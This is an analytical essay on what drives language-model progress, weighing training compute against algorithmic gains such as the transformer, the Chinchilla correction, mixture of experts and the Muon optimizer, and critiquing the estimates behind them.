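| Models compared | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | About 5,000x more | 50x less |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

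The added compute alone would have produced a larger improvement in the best model than the one observed, and GPT-4.5 apparently used its compute poorly. Methods mattered far more for small models, where shared progress and the developers' own techniques made up for a 50-fold cut in compute. Some of that saving comes from distillation, because Nvidia made Minitron from a larger model and the 50-fold figure excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

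In the equation, a 100-fold gain in efficiency raises the log-odds by 1.6, the same as a 100-fold increase in compute. Compute has the larger share of the progress because it grew by about 5,000x, while shared efficiency grew by 7.5x. Compute's high share in the past is therefore weak evidence against a large algorithmic discovery in the future.

### Where the 5,000x comes from

The 5,000x figure depends on a single estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, taken from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and warn that such estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times less, and labels the figure low-precision. In its overall summary, Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

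With Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5, compute at the top grew about 80x instead of 5,000x. If β stays at 0.79, compute then contributes 1.5 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, or about 60%, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks inefficient. But Epoch appears to have inferred that figure from the model's test scores by assuming a typical efficiency, so we can't use it to judge the model's efficiency. In a newsletter, Epoch guessed that GPT-4.5 had used slightly less compute than Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute's share would be about 85%.

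Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any LifeArchitect figures. The best model in the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, for which they used a compute figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute again contributes 1.5 to the rise, which is about 1.8 based on the two scores, although 2.5 is printed in their table.

This check has a problem too, because it seems to overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but 6 × 10²⁵ is roughly what the 6ND rule gives if N counts all of them. Epoch AI doesn't include DeepSeek-V3 in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Scher used an estimate of about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. If the original took no more than that, compute grew less than fivefold from Llama 2 70B, and its contribution falls to about 0.5 of the 1.8 points. This is only a rough guide, because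 correcting every model of this kind would also change β.

The value of β is less certain near the frontier. A regression on the larger half of the major developers' models gives 0.47 instead of 0.79. At 0.47, compute contributes 1.7 of the 2.5 points for GPT-4.5, even if the model did use 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same regression puts shared progress at about 50x instead of 7.5x, though it covers only 61 models.

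A second test, MATH Level 5, gave similar results. Compute's share for the best model went from 75% to 73%, and shared progress was worth 11x. The findings are therefore less likely to be specific to MMLU-Pro, but the compute figures have the same faults. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use to answer. With them included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although compute was still the largest contributor.

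It is reasonable to think that compute was the main driver of the best scores up to early 2025, but the 88% figure is more precise than the data allow and probably too high.

### Time saved at work, and progress before 2023

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measures AI progress by how much time models save people rather than by the models' test scores. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were randomly assigned to do professional tasks without AI or with one of 13 models. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. People with a model one year newer finished about 8% sooner. Merali attributes 56% of this gain to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress, which here includes better data and users' growing skill.

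Each tenfold increase in training compute went with a fall of 0.061 in the logarithm of the time taken, and training compute grew about 6.1x a year. Compute therefore accounts for 0.061 × log₁₀ 6.1, or 0.048, of the total yearly fall of 0.083. Algorithms account for the remaining 0.035. That makes the split 58% compute and 42% algorithms, as in the paper's discussion.

The experiment can't support either version. The standard error of the compute effect is 0.059, almost as large as the effect, so compute's share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The two numbers in the subtraction also come from different groups. The yearly gain includes people without AI, whom Merali treated as having a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI. The compute effect covers only people who had a model, and it doesn't hold release dates fixed, so it may include some of the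 benefit of newer methods.

Merali also graded the quality of the work. On analysis and writing tasks, the scores of models working alone rose by about half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute. People using those models scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, so there was no gain in quality to attribute to compute or anything else.

For earlier years, Ho and colleagues applied a Shapley decomposition to the formula in their 2024 paper. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in predicting text to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to algorithms. Scale accounts for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a better one from 2016, and 93% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to OpenAI's GPT-3. Recurrent networks, the main design before the transformer, read text one token at a time.

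Algorithms' share of progress probably fell in the later period because laboratories began to spend much more on compute, rather than because algorithmic progress slowed. Ho and colleagues found no clear fall in the rate of algorithmic progress after the transformer. Even this division may overstate how much algorithms contribute independently of compute, since Gundlach and colleagues argue that many of the measured gains appeared only because training runs grew.

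### GPT-5 and the growth of training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The recent part of the trend is less certain because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025.

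The trend describes the largest training runs, which often don't produce the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown 56-fold in that time. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, a threefold increase raises the log-odds by less than 0.4. If Epoch is right, the size of the final training run therefore explains little of those models' improvement over GPT-4.

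The clearest case is GPT-5, released in August 2025, which probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better on many tasks. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-4.5 had already suggested that size wasn't enough. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

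OpenAI got better performance with less compute by spending on post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods behind reasoning models then let developers cut pretraining compute by about 10x without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves what had taken $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments.

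In Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training, although more compute for initial training still helps.

The claim that compute explains nearly all progress fits the years of ever-larger pretraining runs better than the period since late 2024. It can still hold only if compute is defined more broadly. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run for its flagship model shrank. Much of that spending goes on experiments. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer, and a laboratory may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one.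 Counting all of this would raise compute's share of progress again, but nobody outside the laboratories has the figures.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon make up too much of the total to keep growing so fast at little extra cost. GPT-6 Astra now leads Epoch's index with a score of 166, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*.

### What limits further growth

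Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has increased 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. At the current pace, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If they then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

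Developers can make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that means building more data centres or connecting those they have. In a discussion excerpted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said GPT-4.5 was already too large to train on a single cluster, so OpenAI had to use several. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

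The world's supply of chips also limits how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023. A laboratory can increase its compute faster than the world's total grows only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates how long they could keep increasing their share. If the two started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

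After that, the leading laboratories could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's output. To sustain growth of 4x a year, that spending would have to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips for years, and chips would keep improving. Bengio and colleagues also name energy and data as possible bottlenecks before 2030.

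Mertens and colleagues think that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth slows, as it comes to depend more on better methods. If training compute grew 2.5x a year instead of 5x, efficiency would have to improve by an extra factor of 2 every year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. A single discovery that improved efficiency tenfold would cover that shortfall for a little over three years.

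## The move from recurrent networks to the transformer

The transformer is the best-documented discovery of that size. It replaced recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which date from 1997. Researchers can still measure the gain by training both designs on the same text. The size of the gain depends on how much compute the models get.

### Reading in sequence and reading all at once

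An LSTM reads text in order and carries a memory, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. It updates the memory at every token:

memory(t) = keep(t) × memory(t − 1) + write(t) × new(t)

Here t is the position in the text, and new(t) is content that the network calculates from the current token and its own previous output. The network also calculates keep(t) and write(t), lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each old entry to keep and how much new content to add. Suppose a story gives a dog's name in its first sentence and uses it again 800 tokens later. To predict the name, the LSTM must have preserved it through 800 updates, in a memory that also has to hold everything else useful.

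A transformer can go back to the earlier text directly, through a calculation called attention. For each position i, it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each of them a list of numbers. It then compares the query with the keys of all positions j up to and including i:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The product qᵢ · kⱼ is large when the query and the key match well, and d is the length of each list. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1, so the output is an average of the values, weighted toward the positions that match best. The model can use a name 800 tokens back as easily as the previous word.

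This design also suits modern chips, which do thousands of multiplications at once. An LSTM can't start on token 500 of a text until it has finished token 499, because it needs the memory from that step. During training, a transformer has the whole text available and can process every position in parallel, although it still generates text one token at a time. Parallel training lets large runs finish much sooner but doesn't change the number of FLOP, so a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP leaves this benefit out. A drawback of attention is that the number of pairs of positions grows with the square of the text's length.

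Any saving in FLOP has to come from learning more per operation, and much of that seems to come from better use of context. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. With the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well.

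### Testing one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, set out to find which discoveries made up the 22,000x gain claimed for 2012 to 2023. They started with ablations on a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older one and measuring how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very weak and typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

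| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW) instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| A newer way of marking each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44x |
| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
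| A different schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | Under 1.05x |

None of these reaches 2x, and their combined gain is less than the product of their individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form. The separate measurements implied that the modern version would be 3.55x as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33x. They attribute the shortfall to old components doing more harm in a modern design than in their original one. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted lines gives 2.7x.

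The change from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9x gain at this loss, so the early transformer accounts for about 6x of it. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they couldn't test at this size, such as better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76x, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with compute

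Part of the missing factor could come from gains that are larger in larger training runs. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained families of LSTMs and transformers at a dozen or more sizes each, on a filtered collection of web pages called C4. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. For each family, they fitted a scaling law to the best loss at each level of compute:

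L − E = A · C^(−α)

With the irreducible loss E set at 1.9, the modern transformer has A = 86.2 and α = 0.093, while the LSTM has A = 39.7 and α = 0.067. A tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the transformer's reducible loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. The retro transformer's exponent, 0.089, is close to the modern one's, so the later changes to the transformer barely affected its scaling.

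The compute-equivalent gain follows from the two laws. Let C_T and C_L be the compute that the transformer and the LSTM need to reach the same loss, and give A and α the same labels. Then:

A_L · C_L^(−α_L) = A_T · C_T^(−α_T)

Solving for C_L and dividing by C_T gives the multiplier:

f = C_L / C_T = (A_L / A_T)^(1/α_L) · C_T^(α_T/α_L − 1)

With the measured exponents, the power of C_T is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and f would be the same at every scale.

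At the same loss of 5.3, which is a reducible loss of 3.4, the transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093) FLOP, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁵. The LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067), or about 8.5 × 10¹⁵. The ratio is 6.8, slightly below the published 7.9x because the published constants are rounded. Gundlach and colleagues get 29x at a stricter loss threshold and about 77x at the compute typical of 2017. Extending the same formula to a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives about 3,600x.

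That last number is only one of two reasonable measures of the gain. A transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would be as good as an LSTM with 3,600 times as much compute, but a transformer would need only about 1/360 as much compute to match an LSTM with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Both figures follow from the same two lines, yet they differ by a factor of ten. The formal definition of f(C) uses the compute of the old method as C, but the published results for 2023 can be reproduced only if C is the compute of the new one.

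The transformer's efficiency gain over recurrent networks was about 8x at 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the scaling trends continue, the gain was hundreds or thousands of times at the amount of compute a large laboratory used in 2023.

### The Chinchilla correction

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake about how to divide training compute between model size and text. Training compute, C, is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of it can train a model with more parameters (N) on less text (D), or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text.

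In 2022, Google DeepMind researchers published the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. They found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model, and demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much less efficient the old advice was by treating the DeepMind law as exact and applying it to both recipes, so this part of their work involves no new training runs.

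With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the old advice was to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens of text. According to the DeepMind formula, a model with 3.2 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3.7x less compute. By the same formula, the saving from the correction is about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18x at 10²⁴.

This may be why nobody corrected the mistake until 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that it mattered little until training runs became very large, and that researchers then found it fairly soon. Finding it also required a series of expensive runs at different sizes. The correction is an unusual kind of algorithmic progress because it needed no new method, and the field can gain from it only once.

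### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results to account for progress up to 2023. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, moving from the LSTM to a transformer sized by the old advice contributes 352x. The Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7x, and the changes whose value doesn't depend on scale contribute 2.6x. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year.

Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla correction for another 16%. The 352x figure understates the transformer's gain in one respect, because it compares a poorly sized transformer with LSTMs on their best fitted line. If both are well sized, the gain is about 1,300x.

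The total has changed between versions of the paper. The abstract in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, still has Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figure of 6,930x. Commentators often quote the first version's figure of more than 20,000x for the larger training runs of 2025. The current total of 3,360x is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x it was meant to explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations could explain the gap. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, since the preferred rate in the study behind the 22,000x gives only about 7,400x.

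### Progress that depends on the baseline

A gain that grows with compute can look like a steady flow of inventions. Suppose a laboratory settles on one type of transformer, a mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token), and then changes only the size of its training runs. Growing compute by only about 3.5x a year would raise its models' efficiency relative to LSTMs by about 63% a year, because 3.5^0.39 is 1.63. Their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, would stay at about 2x.

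Studies that estimate progress from published models can easily count growth of this kind as algorithmic progress. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM is ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018, they record a tenfold algorithmic gain even though, by assumption, nobody improved the algorithm in that period.

The transformer's saving over an LSTM is still real, and it grows. But it is a mistake to project the rate forward as the pace at which a laboratory will improve on its current methods, because a company that already trains transformers gains nothing when the saving over LSTMs grows.

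Small developers also gained much less from better algorithms than large ones did. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20x, less than the 32x they expect from Moore's law over the same time. University researchers who felt that better chips had helped them more than better algorithms may have been right.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

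Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study behind the 22,000x figure, largely accepts this criticism of his estimate. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that the lines have to be extended far beyond the experiments. These ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. The LSTM's line has to be extended by at least five more powers of ten to reach 2023, and much further to estimate the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer of that year. The difference in slope could change over that range. Even the 29x figure seems to rely on an extended line, since an LSTM would need roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the loss in question.

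Small errors in the slope become very large over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, or only about 0.0065, while keeping the LSTM's fitted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Another version of the test, which holds the constant A fixed, gives a range from 17x to 2.16 million, but it is less informative because it also changes the predicted losses at the scales where they trained models. In both versions, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still account for most of the total. Changing the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect.

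The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, so the larger worry is whether the experiment was fair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and they tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size. But they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap. They also use the one-layer LSTM to represent networks thousands of times larger, which would probably have more than one layer.

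The LSTM's training carried corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes it harder to learn connections across longer distances. But every text was only 128 tokens long, so the transformer had little opportunity to use its advantage on distant context. The models were also so small that their vocabulary tables took up much of their size. In the largest LSTM, the table holds about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving roughly 1.2 million for the rest of the network. It's hard to be confident that such a network shows how a large LSTM would behave.

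Other experiments give mixed evidence. The transformer's exponent agrees well with a larger replication on similar data, which found values from 0.092 to 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study of speech models in which transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs. But machine translation work they cite found little difference in how several designs, including mixtures of transformers and LSTMs, improved with more data.

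Recurrence may not be the cause of the poor scaling. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), written by the developers of a redesigned LSTM, reports that their model is "Pareto-dominant" on loss against training compute, meaning that at a given compute it does at least as well as the transformers they compared it with. If that result holds up, a better recurrent network was possible all along, and the historical gain measures only the transformer's advantage over the particular LSTMs people were using.

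Data is the largest omission. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, partly because losses measured on different collections of text can't be compared. Better data could also change the slope of a scaling law. Ho thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, since models improved a great deal in the year before his February 2026 essay while training compute grew little. Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute can't explain improvement when compute stays roughly the same.

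I put much more weight on the direction of the result than on its size. The transformer's advantage over old-style LSTMs probably grows with compute, and the experiments show this across a few powers of ten. The 3,360x figure is a rough illustration of how large the advantage could become if that trend continues.

### If compute stopped growing

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers what this would mean for forecasts. It uses the first version of the paper, in which efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155x, and the compute requirement would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155x is the transformer's advantage at that scale, so someone who already had transformers would have seen very little progress.

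This suggests that algorithmic progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing. Ho thinks earlier models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI systems keeps speeding up without more chips, overestimated researchers' contribution by including gains that came from larger training runs. He now considers such an explosion less likely, though still possible.

Forethought argues that the evidence could also be a reason to be less confident that progress will be slow. If most good ideas don't depend on scale, researchers draw from the same pool of ideas at every level of compute, and past rates of progress are a fair guide to future ones. If most do depend on scale, past rates are a poor guide, because each increase in compute makes new ideas useful and nobody knows how many the next increase will add. For example, a burst of automated research that began with training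 runs of 10³² FLOP might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷.

Larger runs would also make such ideas easier to notice. A researcher who tries a new method usually compares a rough first attempt with a baseline that others have spent years tuning, so a gain of 1.5x can easily disappear. Forethought imagines a world that had never found the transformer and was still training LSTMs with the compute of 2026. Even a terrible implementation of the transformer would beat the LSTMs, perhaps by 100x instead of 1,000x.

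For this reason, Forethought doubts plans that would hold back algorithms while letting training runs keep growing. It is more optimistic about limiting the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and ban much research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3x a year. If most of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and the ban would be less necessary.

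This reasoning is sound for pretraining loss, but a regulator cares about what models can do. Distillation and better data would still let developers get more capability from a fixed amount of compute, and the experiments behind the argument tested neither. Forethought thinks newer post-training methods probably depend on scale too, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

### Whether another gain would look the same

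The transformer shows that a change of architecture, with no new hardware or data, can bring a larger gain than all the small changes in the ablations combined. But we can't estimate from one case how often such discoveries come along.

The move to the transformer also suggests how easy a similar advance would be to detect. The transformer's 8x advantage appears at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can perform in about three seconds. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight older chips. If a successor had a similar lead over today's transformers, a student could demonstrate it in an afternoon. Thousands of researchers have been able to try this since 2017, which is decent evidence that no such design is easy to find.

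A method could also start behind the transformer and overtake it only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Suppose its advantage grew at the same rate as the transformer's did over the LSTM, but it only matched the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP. In a test at 10¹⁷ FLOP, it would need about 15 times as much compute as a transformer, and any sensible researcher would drop it. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be more than 200 times as compute-efficient as a transformer. Nobody has publicly shown an architecture that behaves this way. The Chinchilla correction comes closest, since it gave almost no efficiency gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and would give a gain of about 18x at 10²⁴.

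Byrnes is more pessimistic about the current approach, because he thinks the history of language models supports the view that people working on one approach quickly get close to its maximum efficiency. Ho also suspects that big improvements at the same compute are hard to find, since researchers would probably have found them already. That argument is weaker for gains that appear only above 10²⁰ FLOP, because far fewer people have been able to look for them.

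## Smaller improvements to the transformer

The transformer still has no successor, but developers have changed almost every part of it since 2017. They have redesigned its layers, the rule that adjusts its parameters, the way it stores earlier text and the code that runs it on chips. Most of these changes bring gains below 2x, though mixture of experts probably brings a good deal more.

Some of the changes reduce the number of operations in a training run, and others only make the same operations faster or cheaper. The time a run takes shows why this matters:

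time = C / (n × F × u)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of each chip, and u is utilization, the share of that peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. A run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, takes 8.3 hours at 40% utilization. A better algorithm lowers C, and nobody knows how far C can fall. Better code raises u, but because u cannot exceed 100%, it could speed up this run by at most 2.5x, to 3.3 hours.

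Large training runs have made little progress toward that limit. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collected published figures for utilization, which include 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55% for the MegaScale system in 2024 and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips, so engineers have to keep improving their code to stop utilization from falling.

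### Using part of the network for each token

In each layer of an ordinary transformer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the best few:

output(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

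Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. In each such layer, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so developers can add experts to give the model more room for knowledge with almost no increase in FLOP.

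Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the saving in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, most of them using between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In one series they kept the compute per token fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. The loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank to 0.8%, the smallest they tried.

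The saving also grew with compute. With about 3% of the experts active, the fitted formula gives a compute-equivalent gain over an ordinary transformer of roughly 4.5x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7x at 10²². The gain rises by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

To check the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained two larger models on the same trillion tokens, an ordinary transformer with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion. The mixture of experts used only 0.85 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about a seventh of the compute. The models' final losses differed by about 0.01, and the mixture of experts had a slightly higher average score across many benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0). It did much worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (36 against 48). This is good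 evidence for a gain of about 7x on most measures, though it comes from one pair of models.

If the trend continued to 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain would be about 14x, but nobody has published a comparison at that size. Clark and others concluded in 2022 that the advantage fades in larger models. Tian and colleagues think that comparison put mixtures of experts at a disadvantage, because Clark's team trained every model on the same amount of text and mixtures of experts need more. Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions under which adding experts mostly changes the constants in a scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged, which would make the gain about the same at every scale.

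A sevenfold saving in FLOP is worth less than that in money. The chips have to hold every expert in memory, including those that a given token doesn't use, and they spend time sending tokens to one another. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied this at Amazon with models of up to 79 billion parameters. When they counted only FLOP, the sparsest model, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive for any one token, was always best. They then asked what four servers could train in five days. With more than 96% of the parameters inactive, utilization was so low that the servers couldn't finish the planned FLOP in time. The best model for that hardware was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's.

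### Optimizers and their baselines

The optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training text into changes to the parameters. For nearly a decade almost everyone used AdamW or its close relative Adam, which treat every parameter separately. Leaving out a term that keeps parameters small, AdamW's rule is:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

For each parameter w, the training program keeps a running average m of the gradient (the direction that would increase the loss) and a running average v of the gradient's square. The learning rate η sets the step size, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradient is usually large therefore takes smaller steps relative to that gradient.

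Muon, published in 2024, treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix. The matrix of averaged gradients, M, can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ gives the strength of each. Muon discards Σ and uses approximately UVᵀ as the update, so a few strong directions can't dominate it. Computing this takes about five rounds of matrix multiplication, which AdamW doesn't need.

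Estimates of the benefit of the Muon optimizer vary a lot. In experiments with several model sizes, *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP to reach the same loss, a gain of about 2x. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a saving of 10–15% of the training tokens, a gain of at most 1.2x.

Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested an AdamW recipe that many papers had used for comparison. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters as much as 2x faster just by choosing a better learning rate. A paper that claims a 2x gain over that recipe may therefore have found no more than better-tuned AdamW would provide.

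They then tuned 11 optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing helped. For each optimizer, they calculated how many tokens a well-tuned AdamW would need to reach the same loss, and divided that by the number the optimizer had used. No optimizer exceeded 1.4x. Muon and others that work on whole matrices did best, but their advantage shrank from 1.3–1.4x in models with 130 million parameters to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At that size they no longer improved benchmark scores, and a variant of AdamW did about as well. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

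That prediction is the weakest part of the study, because it extends the curve to models almost six times larger than any that Wen and colleagues trained. The choices of some developers of very large models are also evidence against it. Moonshot used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. These companies presumably ran their own tests first, but a company would adopt Muon for a 1.1x gain too. Kimi K2's developers may also have valued stability as much as speed, since they trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

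Muon's extra arithmetic can also cancel its benefit. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters on a single chip. Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW after the same amount of text. But Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW's, so AdamW was slightly ahead after the same number of minutes. They used Muon's standard code and warn against applying the result to large models, where the overhead is much smaller. Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the overhead to under 10%.

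### Memory, precision and faster code

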